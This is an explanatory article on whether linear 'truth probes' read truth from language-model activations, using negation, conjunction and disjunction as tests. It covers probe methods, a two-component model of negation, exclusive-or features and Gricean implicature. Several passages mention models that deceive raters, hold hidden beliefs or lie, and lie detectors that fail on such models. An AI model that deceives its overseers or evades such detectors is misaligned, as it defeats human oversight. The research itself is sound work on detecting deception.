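# Negated and compound statements as a test of truth probes in language models

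## Truth probes and what they might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from a language model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it processes the sentence. To train a probe, researchers give the model sentences labeled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and fit the classifier to the resulting internal states without changing the model. Probes often do well on simple factual sentences, sometimes almost perfectly.

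Researchers disagree about what the classifiers detect. The words in true sentences tend to occur together more often than those in false ones, and more people tend to believe true sentences. A classifier that relied on one of these differences would look the same as one that detected truth, until someone tested it on sentences where word co-occurrence or popular belief didn't match truth. Adding "not", "and" or "or" to a sentence is an easy way to make such tests, because these words can change whether the sentence is true while leaving most of its wording in place.

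### From a sentence to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using only the previous vectors of that token and the tokens before it. An activation is the vector at one token position after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that researchers often use in probing studies, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations and the researcher has to pick one.

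Most truth probes read the activation at the statement's final full stop, for two reasons. The first is that information in these models flows only forward. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the activation at "The" in "The earth is round" cannot contain anything about "round", while the activation at the last position can draw on the whole sentence. The second reason is experimental. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models a prompt that ended by asking for a verdict on "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", making the statement true. Copying moved the verdict toward "TRUE" at three places: the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model produces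 its answer. Of these, the end of the statement is the natural place to look for a stored judgment of the whole sentence. However, the largest model they studied showed this pattern for cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along the sentence gives the probability of the text:

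$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each extra token lowers a sentence's probability, and a rare word lowers it a lot, so the probability depends heavily on length and vocabulary. For example, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports that OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates".

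### Three ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation $x$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weight vector $w$ is the truth direction. Moving an activation along $w$ raises the probe's score, and moving it at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score. Some papers, such as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), subtract the average activation first and drop the constant $b$. Linear probes are attractive because they can do very little computation of their own, so if one succeeds, the model must already represent the relevant information in a simple form.

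Logistic regression is the standard way to choose $w$. With labels $y_i=1$ for true and $y_i=0$ for false, it minimizes

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\big],$$

which punishes confident mistakes hardest. Marks and Tegmark describe a weakness. Suppose the activations also encode some irrelevant feature, along a direction that is not at right angles to truth. Logistic regression will tilt $w$ to cancel the interference. The tilted probe classifies well, but $w$ no longer points along the direction in which the model encodes truth.

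Their alternative needs no optimization. It averages the activations of the true statements and of the false ones, then subtracts the second average from the first, $\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$. The method needs little data. For example, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computes a direction for correct answers from fifty labeled examples.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced, uses no truth labels at all. It starts from contrast pairs: the same question answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and "No" ($x^-$), or a statement and its negation. One member of each pair must be true and the other false. The two also differ in an uninteresting way, the word "Yes" or "No" itself, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from one group and the average "No" activation from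 the other. It then looks for a probe that makes the sum of two losses small, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A useless probe that gives 0.5 for every statement would minimize this loss, and the confidence loss rules that out. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The useless probe has losses of 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25.

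Truth does not appear in either loss, which causes two problems. The smaller one is that the method finds two groups of statements without identifying which is true. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could in principle resolve this, because joining a true and a false statement with "and" gives a false one, so the group it falls into should be the false group. The larger problem is that a probe can reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. Subtracting the averages should prevent this, but when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain statements and their negations, the probes often learned this solution anyway, with accuracy barely above chance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even where the subtraction works, the most prominent remaining difference may not be the model's knowledge.

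### Scoring a probe

A probe's accuracy, the share of sentences it labels correctly, depends on the threshold score above which a sentence counts as true. Azaria and Mitchell tested a classifier on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labeled 62% of them correctly, because it gave most sentences high scores. With a threshold of about 0.87, it labeled 71% correctly.

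AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates true from false sentences almost perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores.

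Transfer is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement classifies another. For example, a probe can be trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published accuracies of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe on this task with those of a classifier that uses only the words and word sequences in each sentence. The word-based classifier got every "smaller" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers tend to come first in true "larger" statements. The probe did almost as badly on Llama-2-13B, with 7% accuracy. On the much larger Llama-2-70B it reached 55%, which is still poor but no longer resembles the word-based classifier's result.

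Such controls mostly favor the probes. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that on most truth datasets, the wording alone predicts the label at close to chance. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked for a different artifact by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Probes on the randomized model had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained one, so the probes depend on something the model learned in training. However, a word-based classifier has no information about which words go together in the world, and the language model does. A probe could therefore beat the wording control by detecting that the model associates Paris with France, without detecting whether the sentence is true.

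### Why researchers want truth probes

A model's output can differ from what it represents internally. Burns and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate human text will reproduce common misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. If the model still represents what is true, a probe might recover it.

Their paper appeared in December 2022 and in conference form in 2023. They tested six models on ten datasets but left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten. Across the other five models, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When they put questions with wrong answers before the real question, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to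 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady. They report in a footnote that questions with correct answers had much the same effect on the model, which makes this result weaker evidence than it looks.

Azaria and Mitchell followed in April 2023. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly was little better than guessing. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so strictly speaking they had not found a truth direction. Within months, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes of this kind failed on sentences with "not", and the dispute has continued since.

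Some models' answers don't match what they represent internally. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes could decode the truth of plain and negated statements at or near ceiling in all six base models he studied (models before the training that turns them into assistants), although several of them gave poor answers. Assistant training fixed the answers. Such gaps may be uncommon, however. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* answers its question with "Mostly Not" in its full title.

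Lie detection is the application that attracts the most interest, but probes are not yet reliable at it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 open-weight models. The detectors caught lies that a prompt had requested, and worked better on more capable models, but the activation probes' performance dropped sharply on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of eight existing probes failed when a model played a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They recommend training data in which truth is no longer correlated with other concepts, which requires knowing what those concepts are.

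### Four things a probe might track

Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen properties that coincide with truth on the usual datasets, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Most of the dispute over what truth probes read is about four candidates.

Propositional truth is whether the whole sentence, taken literally, is true. Text probability is how likely the model finds the sentence as a string of tokens. Association is how strongly the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. Marks and Tegmark call this "close association" and suggest that a model may represent it at an intermediate stage, before it represents anything as abstract as truth. Common belief is whether most people would accept the sentence. Text probability and association are forms of surface plausibility, which depends on the words and not on whether the sentence is true.

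| Sentence | True? | Association of city and country | Text probability | Commonly believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Strong | High | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | Weak | Low | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Strong | Lower than without "not", but higher than for "not in Australia" | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | Weak | Low | Yes |

The four columns agree in both affirmative rows. A probe trained only on such sentences could be tracking any of the four, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

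Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" makes the sentence false but keeps the association between Paris and France, since both names are still there. It also changes the probability of the text, but for reasons other than truth. OPT-6.7b assigned "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" a probability about 16 times lower than the same sentence without "not", yet still some 400 times higher than the true but odd "Jennifer Aniston is a female person". Among negated sentences, false ones can be more probable than true ones. Marks and Tegmark report that Llama-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", and that truth and text probability correlate negatively across their negated statements.

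Common belief is harder to shake off. Nearly everyone knows where Paris is, so belief follows truth in all four rows, and negation cannot pull them apart. Logical consistency doesn't help either. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any property $P$ whatever,

$$\Pr\big(x\wedge P(x)\big)+\Pr\big(\neg x\vee\neg P(x)\big)=1,$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the same kind of sum rule as a probe for truth. Separating the two takes sentences about which most people are wrong, and those are awkward to collect, because whoever labels them has to be right. (Azaria and Mitchell's data include the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann single out as not clearly true.) Marks and Tegmark concede that their own statements, chosen to be uncontroversial, cannot separate truth from what people widely believe. A probe that passes every test with "not",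 "and" and "or" may therefore still be a probe for common belief.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a later paper by the same two philosophers, reflects this. Under its criteria, a representation that counts as a belief should not only be accurate and coherent but also work uniformly across domains, and the model should use it.

### What the connectives do

Logic fixes the truth value of a negated or compound statement from the truth values of its parts. With A and B standing for atomic statements, each making one claim:

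| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

"Or" here is inclusive, meaning the statement is true when at least one part is true. The two middle rows each have one true clause and one false. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" is false. Replacing "and" with "or" makes it true, although both clauses and all the associations between cities and countries stay the same.

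Testing a probe on a new topic is a weak way to tell whether it detects truth or only association. Azaria and Mitchell held out whole topics so that their classifier could not succeed by learning the subject matter. But they made most of their false statements by taking a property from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". In every topic, then, true statements pair things that belong together, and most false ones don't. A probe that detected only this association would still work when moved from cities to chemical elements.

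Connectives break the link between association and truth. Bao and colleagues note that to judge a compound statement correctly, a model has to work out whether each clause is true, recognize which operation the connective stands for, and apply it. Association can at most substitute for judging the clauses, and it provides no information about the connective.

Even so, a probe can pass a test that uses only "and" if its score just rises with the number of plausible clauses. True conjunctions have two plausible clauses, so they score above all the false ones. The same score also works for a test that uses only "or". It fails when both connectives have to use the same threshold, because it gives "A and B" and "A or B" the same value even if only one of the clauses is true, which makes the "and" statement false and the "or" statement true.

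## What logic predicts for a linear probe

A linear probe can do little computation beyond addition. Addition is enough to handle "and" and "or", but it can't handle "not". The numbers below are calculated from the definitions unless a source is named.

### Adding up the clauses

The shortcut of counting plausible clauses is easiest to study as a sum, in which a true clause counts 1 and a false clause counts 0. The sum is the same whether the probe responds to each clause's truth or only to the association between the clause's city and country.

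A probe that only counts true clauses gives true conjunctions a score of 2 and false ones 0 or 1. It gives true disjunctions 1 or 2 and false ones 0, so the AUROC is 1.0 within each type. Any two positive weights on the clauses give the same result. Only mixed cases, with one true clause and one false, distinguish this shortcut from tracking the truth of the whole statement. With equal weights, they all score 1 whichever connective they contain, and a tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC on mixed cases is 0.5.

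Pooling the two kinds of compound into one test set hides most of this failure, and how much it hides depends on how common mixed cases are. If each clause were true half the time, only a quarter of conjunctions would be true. Marks and Tegmark therefore draw each clause to be true with probability $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ in their "and" set and $1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.293$ in their "or" set. Half of each set then comes out true, and the truth of one clause still gives no information about the other. (The obvious alternative is to make half the conjunctions true and split the rest evenly among the three false combinations. That would leave a correlation of 0.25 between the clauses.)

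| Clauses | Share of "and" set | Share of "or" set | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.500 | 0.086 | 2 |
| One true | 0.414 | 0.414 | 1 |
| Both false | 0.086 | 0.500 | 0 |

In an equal pool of the two sets, 41.4% of the true statements are mixed disjunctions and 41.4% of the false ones are mixed conjunctions. The sum ties when it compares one of these with the other, and it ranks every other pair correctly:

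$$\text{AUROC}=1-\tfrac12(0.414)^2\approx0.914$$

Any single threshold gets one whole group of mixed cases wrong, which limits accuracy to 79%. Accuracy is more informative here than the 0.91, since someone who saw only that number would probably think the probe handled both connectives with a bit of noise.

A cruder shortcut is to ignore the first clause. This is natural for a probe, because it usually reads the full stop right after the last clause. In the "and" set, every true statement has a true last clause, but so do 41.4% of the false ones. A probe that judges the last clause perfectly and ignores the first therefore gets an AUROC of $0.586+\tfrac12(0.414)\approx0.793$ on the "and" set and, by symmetry, the same on the "or" set.

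| Score | "And" set | "Or" set | Pooled | Mixed cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of clauses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Last clause | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1 for "or", 0 for "and" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sum of clauses, plus 1 for "or" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A probe that detects only the connective gets a perfect score on the mixed cases in the bottom two rows, so a test can't consist of mixed cases alone. Even with all the cases included, a probe can pass by adding 1 for "or" to the number of true clauses, because true statements then score 2 or 3 and false ones score 0 or 1. The model would only have to represent whether each clause is true and which connective joins them, and the probe would combine the two. The connective is easy to track in Marks and Tegmark's sentences, which begin "It is the case both that" or "It is the case either that".

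A probe trained only on atomic statements, or only on conjunctions, has no data from which to learn the bonus. A probe trained on the pooled sets may learn it, depending on the training method. "Or" is equally common among the true and false statements in those sets, so if the model encodes the clauses and the connective along perpendicular directions, the difference of means gives the connective no weight and the probe stays at 0.91. Logistic regression can learn the bonus and reach 1.0. Good results on mixed cases are therefore much stronger evidence about the model when the probe never saw both connectives in training.

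### Why adding fails for "not"

For some compound statements, no weighted sum of the clauses' truth values can separate the true cases from the false ones with a single threshold. One example is "Exactly one of these two claims is true", which is false when the claims are both true or both false. Logicians call this function exclusive-or, or XOR. Adding the two truth values puts the true cases in the middle, with false cases on either side.

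Negation has the same structure. A sentence that may contain "not" is true if either its underlying claim is true or it contains "not", but not both. Let $a$ be 1 if the underlying claim is true, let $n$ be 1 if the sentence contains "not", and let a probe compute $ua+vn$ with any weights $u$ and $v$.

| Sentence | $a$ | $n$ | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | $u$ | Yes |
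| Paris is not in Australia | 0 | 1 | $v$ | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | 0 | 0 | $0$ | No |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | $u+v$ | No |

Four comparisons determine the AUROC. The first true sentence beats the two false ones if $u>0$ and if $v<0$. The second beats them if $v>0$ and if $u<0$. Whatever the weights, half of these conditions hold, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 when the four kinds of sentence are equally common. (Accuracy can still reach 75%, because a threshold can get three of the four right.)

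*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present in a model, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder has to be to extract it. An activation that encoded the underlying claim and the "not" along separate directions would contain all the information needed to judge the sentence, but no linear probe could decode the answer, because the two have to be combined nonlinearly. If a linear probe separates true from false across a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, then the model has already combined the claim with the "not". This makes "not" a harder test than "and" and "or" together, where the probe could have done the combining.

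### A two-component model of negation

Most probes don't train on such a mixture. They train on affirmative statements and then face negated ones, and a small model shows what to expect. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $\pi$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Suppose the part of the activation that depends on truth is

$$x=\tau g\,e_1+\tau\pi p\,e_2,$$

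where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $g$ and $p$ are the strengths of the two components. Along $e_1$, the general truth direction, true statements lie on the positive side whatever their polarity. Along $e_2$, the polarity-sensitive direction, true affirmative statements lie on the positive side and true negated ones on the negative side.

Now fit a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements. The true ones sit at $(g,p)$ and the false ones at $(-g,-p)$, so the probe points along $(g,p)$. It gives affirmative statements a score of $\tau(g^2+p^2)$. Negated statements sit at $(\tau g,-\tau p)$, and their score is

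$$\tau g^2-\tau p^2=\tau(g^2-p^2).$$

The probe is perfect on its own kind of statement in every case. What it does on negated ones depends entirely on which component is larger:

| $g$ | $p$ | Affirmative, true / false | Negated, true / false | AUROC on negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +10 / −10 | +8 / −8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | +8 / −8 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | +10 / −10 | −8 / +8 | 0.0 |

An AUROC of 0 on negated statements therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. In the last row, the model has one and the probe puts some weight on it, but the other component outweighs it.

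The polarity-sensitive component depends on the product $\tau\pi$, which is the truth value of the underlying claim with the "not" removed. The product is $+1$ for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and $-1$ for both Australian sentences. It is also an exclusive-or, since it is $+1$ when the statement is either true or negated, but not both. On sentences like these, the truth value of the underlying claim coincides with the association between the city and the country, so the model's algebra can't separate the two readings.

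Researchers have estimated the two components in real models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, follows a 2024 proposal by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. The method takes the true-minus-false difference of means for affirmative statements and the same difference for negated ones. Adding the two differences gives the general direction and subtracting them gives the polarity-sensitive one. In the two-component model, the cosine of the angle between the differences is

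$$c=\frac{g^2-p^2}{g^2+p^2}.$$

Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. That makes $p^2$ about 2.4 times $g^2$, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones. It did, with an AUROC of 0.079.

The size of the effect fits less well than its direction. If random noise has the same spread in every direction, the two AUROCs should be related by

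$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{neg}}=\Phi\big(c\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{\text{aff}})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC on affirmative statements was 0.981, which predicts about 0.19 on negated ones. The real inversion was considerably stronger. The model also assumes that true and false lie equally far apart in both polarities, and presumably at least one of these two assumptions fails.

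A different measurement from the same paper gives the two-component model some further support. Vicidomini took differences between true and false sentences of both polarities, without labeling which were negated, and extracted the direction along which the differences were largest. The model predicts that this is the polarity-sensitive direction whenever $p$ exceeds $g$. The extracted direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

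The balance also changes between layers of a single model, so a paper that tests only one layer could report inversion, chance performance or transfer. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that lies along each direction, which corresponds to $g^2$ and $p^2$ up to a common factor. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.1 for the general direction and 0.38 for the polarity-sensitive one, so $c\approx-0.58$ and a probe should invert. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and a probe should perform at chance. By layer 16 the general direction had the larger share, and a probe should transfer. Their probes did invert in the early layers and transfer from the middle layers on.

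Adding negated statements to the training data fixes the problem in the model, and half of the data needn't be negated. If a fraction $f$ of the training statements are negated, the probe points along $(g,(1-2f)p)$, and it stops inverting once

$$f>\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{g^2}{p^2}\right).$$

With Vicidomini's cosine this threshold is about 29%, and with the layer 7 shares it is about 37%. At exactly half, the polarity-sensitive component cancels and the probe recovers $e_1$. Marks and Tegmark gave the same reason for training on statements together with their opposites: a feature that correlates positively with truth in one set and negatively in the other loses its influence on the probe.

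### Do models represent every exclusive-or?

A linear probe that works for both polarities shows that the model has combined the underlying claim with the "not". This would be less impressive if models combined features indiscriminately. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a model that linearly represents two features will often also linearly represent their exclusive-or, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. Samuel Marks found this so implausible that he ran experiments in 2024 to refute it.

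He took the city statements and their negations from his work with Tegmark and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. One target was whether a sentence either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This feature has no obvious use for a language model. The probes were still perfect or nearly perfect on this exclusive-or and on every other one he tried, including some from random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

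Two controls support the result. Marks subtracted the average activation separately from affirmative and negated statements, which made "contains not" unreadable, but the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" was still readable. He also shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. "Alice" and "not" were still readable in the shuffled model, but the exclusive-or probe no longer beat 75%, the score a probe gets if it is right on three of the four combinations. So the exclusive-or's readability depends on something the model learned. The result may not hold for every model and dataset. Another researcher, using product reviews and a different model, reported with low confidence that a probe got only 75% on an exclusive-or, despite more than 90% on each of the two features it combines.

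Marks and Shah then disagreed about what explained the finding. Shah suggested that a model may represent an exclusive-or because it is useful. For example, a model that reads a claim followed by "Yes" or "No" needs one to tell whether the answer is right, and understanding negation requires combining things with "not". Alternatively, the exclusive-or may be a by-product of other computation. In either case, he expected exclusive-ors to be weaker than the features they combine. By-products should fade as more features are combined, and training should put more of the model's resources into the more useful features.

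Marks accepted that a model might routinely combine features with "not", but he couldn't see what use it would have for combining "true" with "banana". The results from the shuffled model were evidence against pure chance as the explanation. He leaned toward a third explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with some joint property of the two inputs, and the probe adds them up. He wasn't satisfied with this because it seemed to require a lot of such features to produce near-perfect accuracy.

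*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives an example of the incidental explanation. Newgas trained a small network to compute "and" for every pair among 100 inputs, of which only three were on at a time. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, one positive and one negative. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups that respond differently to the four combinations. A weighted sum of their responses can reproduce "and", but also any other function of the two inputs, including exclusive-or, which the network was not trained to compute.

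The same example suggests why exclusive-or features don't constantly mislead probes. In Newgas's calculation, reading out a plain input takes group weights of at most 4, while the exclusive-or takes up to about 13. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it should favor the plain feature. However, Newgas notes that some penalties can reverse this preference, and a network with one hidden layer is much simpler than a language model.

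Marks also worried about capacity, because $N$ features have about $2^N$ exclusive-ors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and linear probes can read grows exponentially with its number of neurons. But this kind of storage relies on few features being active at once, and about half of all the exclusive-ors are true of almost any text. The strongest version of the claim, that every combination of features is readable, can't be right. A theorem of Forster's implies that reading all the exclusive-ors of $N$ independent features takes at least $2^{N/2}$ dimensions. Llama-2-13B's activations have 5,120, which is too few for 25 features. A model can still represent many pairwise exclusive-ors, but the total number of combinations it can represent is limited.

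### Features that never vary in training

The two-component model applies to any feature, not only polarity. Let $\pi$ stand for whether a sentence begins with "Alice" or "Bob", and suppose the model represents the exclusive-or of $\pi$ and truth at strength $p$. A probe trained only on "Alice" sentences will score "Bob" sentences at $\tau(g^2-p^2)$. If exclusive-ors were as strong as plain features, every probe would fall to chance accuracy whenever a feature that was constant in training changed. Marks derived this prediction and pointed out that it is false, since probes often transfer quite well and his own "Alice" probe worked fine on "Bob" sentences.

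The natural resolution is that $p$ is usually smaller than $g$. Marks's plots are consistent with this. The activations varied most along the direction for "not" and third most along the direction for "Alice", while the exclusive-or of the two became visible only from about the sixth direction onward. As Shah argued, a weaker component may do no harm. With $g=2$ and $p=1$, scores shrink from ±5 on "Alice" sentences to ±3 on "Bob" sentences, but the probe still classifies every statement correctly.

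Small components can add up, however. If 100 features are constant in training, each with an exclusive-or a tenth as strong as the general truth component, and all of them change at once, the score is $\tau(g^2-100\cdot g^2/100)=0$. Marks concluded that finding a good truth direction requires training data that varies every feature the model represents, including those unrelated to truth. Shah thought this was an already familiar kind of failure. For example, a game-playing agent trained only with monsters present may keep collecting shields after the monsters are gone. Marks replied that a designer can find and break a correlation between shields and a high score, but can't do so for arbitrary combinations of features that nobody has listed. This seems right in practice, although it matters only if the combinations are strong enough to affect the probe.

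Polarity differs from "Alice" because the exclusive-or of a sentence's truth and its polarity is the truth of the underlying claim. The model plausibly computes this first, then derives the truth of the whole sentence from it. This would explain why $p$ exceeds $g$ in early layers, and why Marks's probes transferred easily from "Alice" to "Bob" but not from affirmative to negated statements.

If a probe succeeds on both polarities, the model has combined the claim with the "not" in a form that a linear probe can read. But Llama-2-13B also combined "Alice" with "not" in such a form, apparently without using the result. So the probe could be reading an incidental exclusive-or of association and polarity, which would match the truth on every city sentence even if the model never treated it as a judgment about the sentence.

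## What speakers convey with "not", "and", "or" and "if"

Truth tables label every statement built with "not", "and" or "or" as true or false. In conversation, people often convey more with these words than the tables capture. "Mary invited John or Bill" usually suggests that Mary didn't invite both, although the table makes the sentence true if she did. Some labels in probing datasets are wrong if that suggestion is part of what the sentence means. If speakers only tend to suggest it, the labels are right, but language models still learned "or" from writers who often meant "not both". Philosophers don't agree on a truth table for "if".

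### Saying and implicating

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) distinguished what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates, or suggests without saying. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker says only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but implicates that he is potentially dishonest.

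Grice explained such inferences by assuming that people in a conversation normally cooperate. He divided the rules they follow, which he called maxims, into four groups:

- Quantity: be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

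A hearer finds an implicature by working out what the speaker must believe for the remark to fit these rules. Suppose two people are planning a trip to France, and one asks where a friend of theirs lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague to be useful, which goes against Quantity. The natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know which town it is, so a more precise answer would have gone against Quality.

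An implicature can be false while what the speaker said is true, and the speaker can cancel it without contradiction by adding a few words. Grice thought that most of the apparent differences between the logical connectives and the English words were implicatures, and therefore that the words themselves mean roughly what the truth tables give. If he was right, a dataset labeled from truth tables has correct labels even where its sentences would mislead a listener.

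### Why "or" suggests ignorance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) lists three conclusions that people normally draw from "Mary is patriotic or quixotic": at least one of the two is true, they aren't both true, and the speaker doesn't know which is true. Only the first follows from the truth table for "or".

The ignorance inference is the easier one to derive. Let $K$ stand for "the speaker knows that". By Quality, someone who says "A or B" should know that at least one clause is true, so $K(A\vee B)$. Saying just "A" would have been shorter and more informative. By Quantity, a speaker who knew A would therefore have said it, so $\neg KA$. The same reasoning gives $\neg KB$. The speaker can't know that A is false either, because together with $K(A\vee B)$ that would reveal B. So

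$$K(A\vee B),\ \neg KA,\ \neg KB\ \Rightarrow\ \neg K\neg A,\ \neg K\neg B,$$

and the speaker must regard both clauses as open possibilities.

This explains why "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Peru" is true but odd. The sentence is true under the truth table for "or" because its first clause is true. But someone who asserted it would suggest that they weren't sure whether Paris is in France and thought Tokyo might be in Peru.

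The two clauses also have nothing to do with each other. Grice held that a speaker needs a reason to believe "A or B" that doesn't depend on having already established either clause. "The keys are in the kitchen or in the car" can meet this condition if the speaker remembers having the keys on arriving home and has since been only in those two places. Evidence of this kind is hard to imagine for the clauses about Paris and Tokyo. The linguist Mandy Simons argued in 2001 that this is why the clauses of a natural "or" statement have to be relevant alternatives to each other.

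Oddness of this sort doesn't make a statement false. In another of Grice's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) retells, a speaker knows that John is in the pub and wants to be unhelpful without lying. He says that John is either in the pub or in the library, which is true but misleads the hearer.

A dataset that joins unrelated facts with "or" consists almost entirely of sentences that nobody would have a reason to say. The false ones, such as "Paris is in Australia or Tokyo is in Peru", are odd too, so oddness doesn't distinguish them from the true ones. But the sentences differ from most uses of "or" in a model's training data.

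### Why "or" suggests "not both"

The second inference relies on comparing "or" with "and". *Some reflections on scalar strength* (Horn, 2021) lists the two words as a scale, like "some, many, most, all" or "warm, hot, boiling". Horn defines such a scale as one where the stronger term entails the weaker one but not the reverse. "And" is stronger than "or" because "A and B" entails "A or B", but "A or B" does not entail "A and B".

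By Quantity, a speaker who knew that both clauses were true would have said "and". The hearer can therefore conclude that the speaker doesn't know that both are true, or $\neg K(A\wedge B)$. This is weaker than "not both". To get the stronger conclusion, the hearer has to assume that the speaker knows one way or the other:

$$\neg K(A\wedge B)\ \text{ and }\ \big[K(A\wedge B)\ \text{or}\ K\neg(A\wedge B)\big]\ \Rightarrow\ K\neg(A\wedge B).$$

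The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disjunction points out that this assumption is awkward. The speaker has just suggested not knowing which clause is true, so there is little reason to expect them to know whether both are. Scott Soames and Horn both concluded in the 1980s that Grice's reasoning alone supports only the weaker inference.

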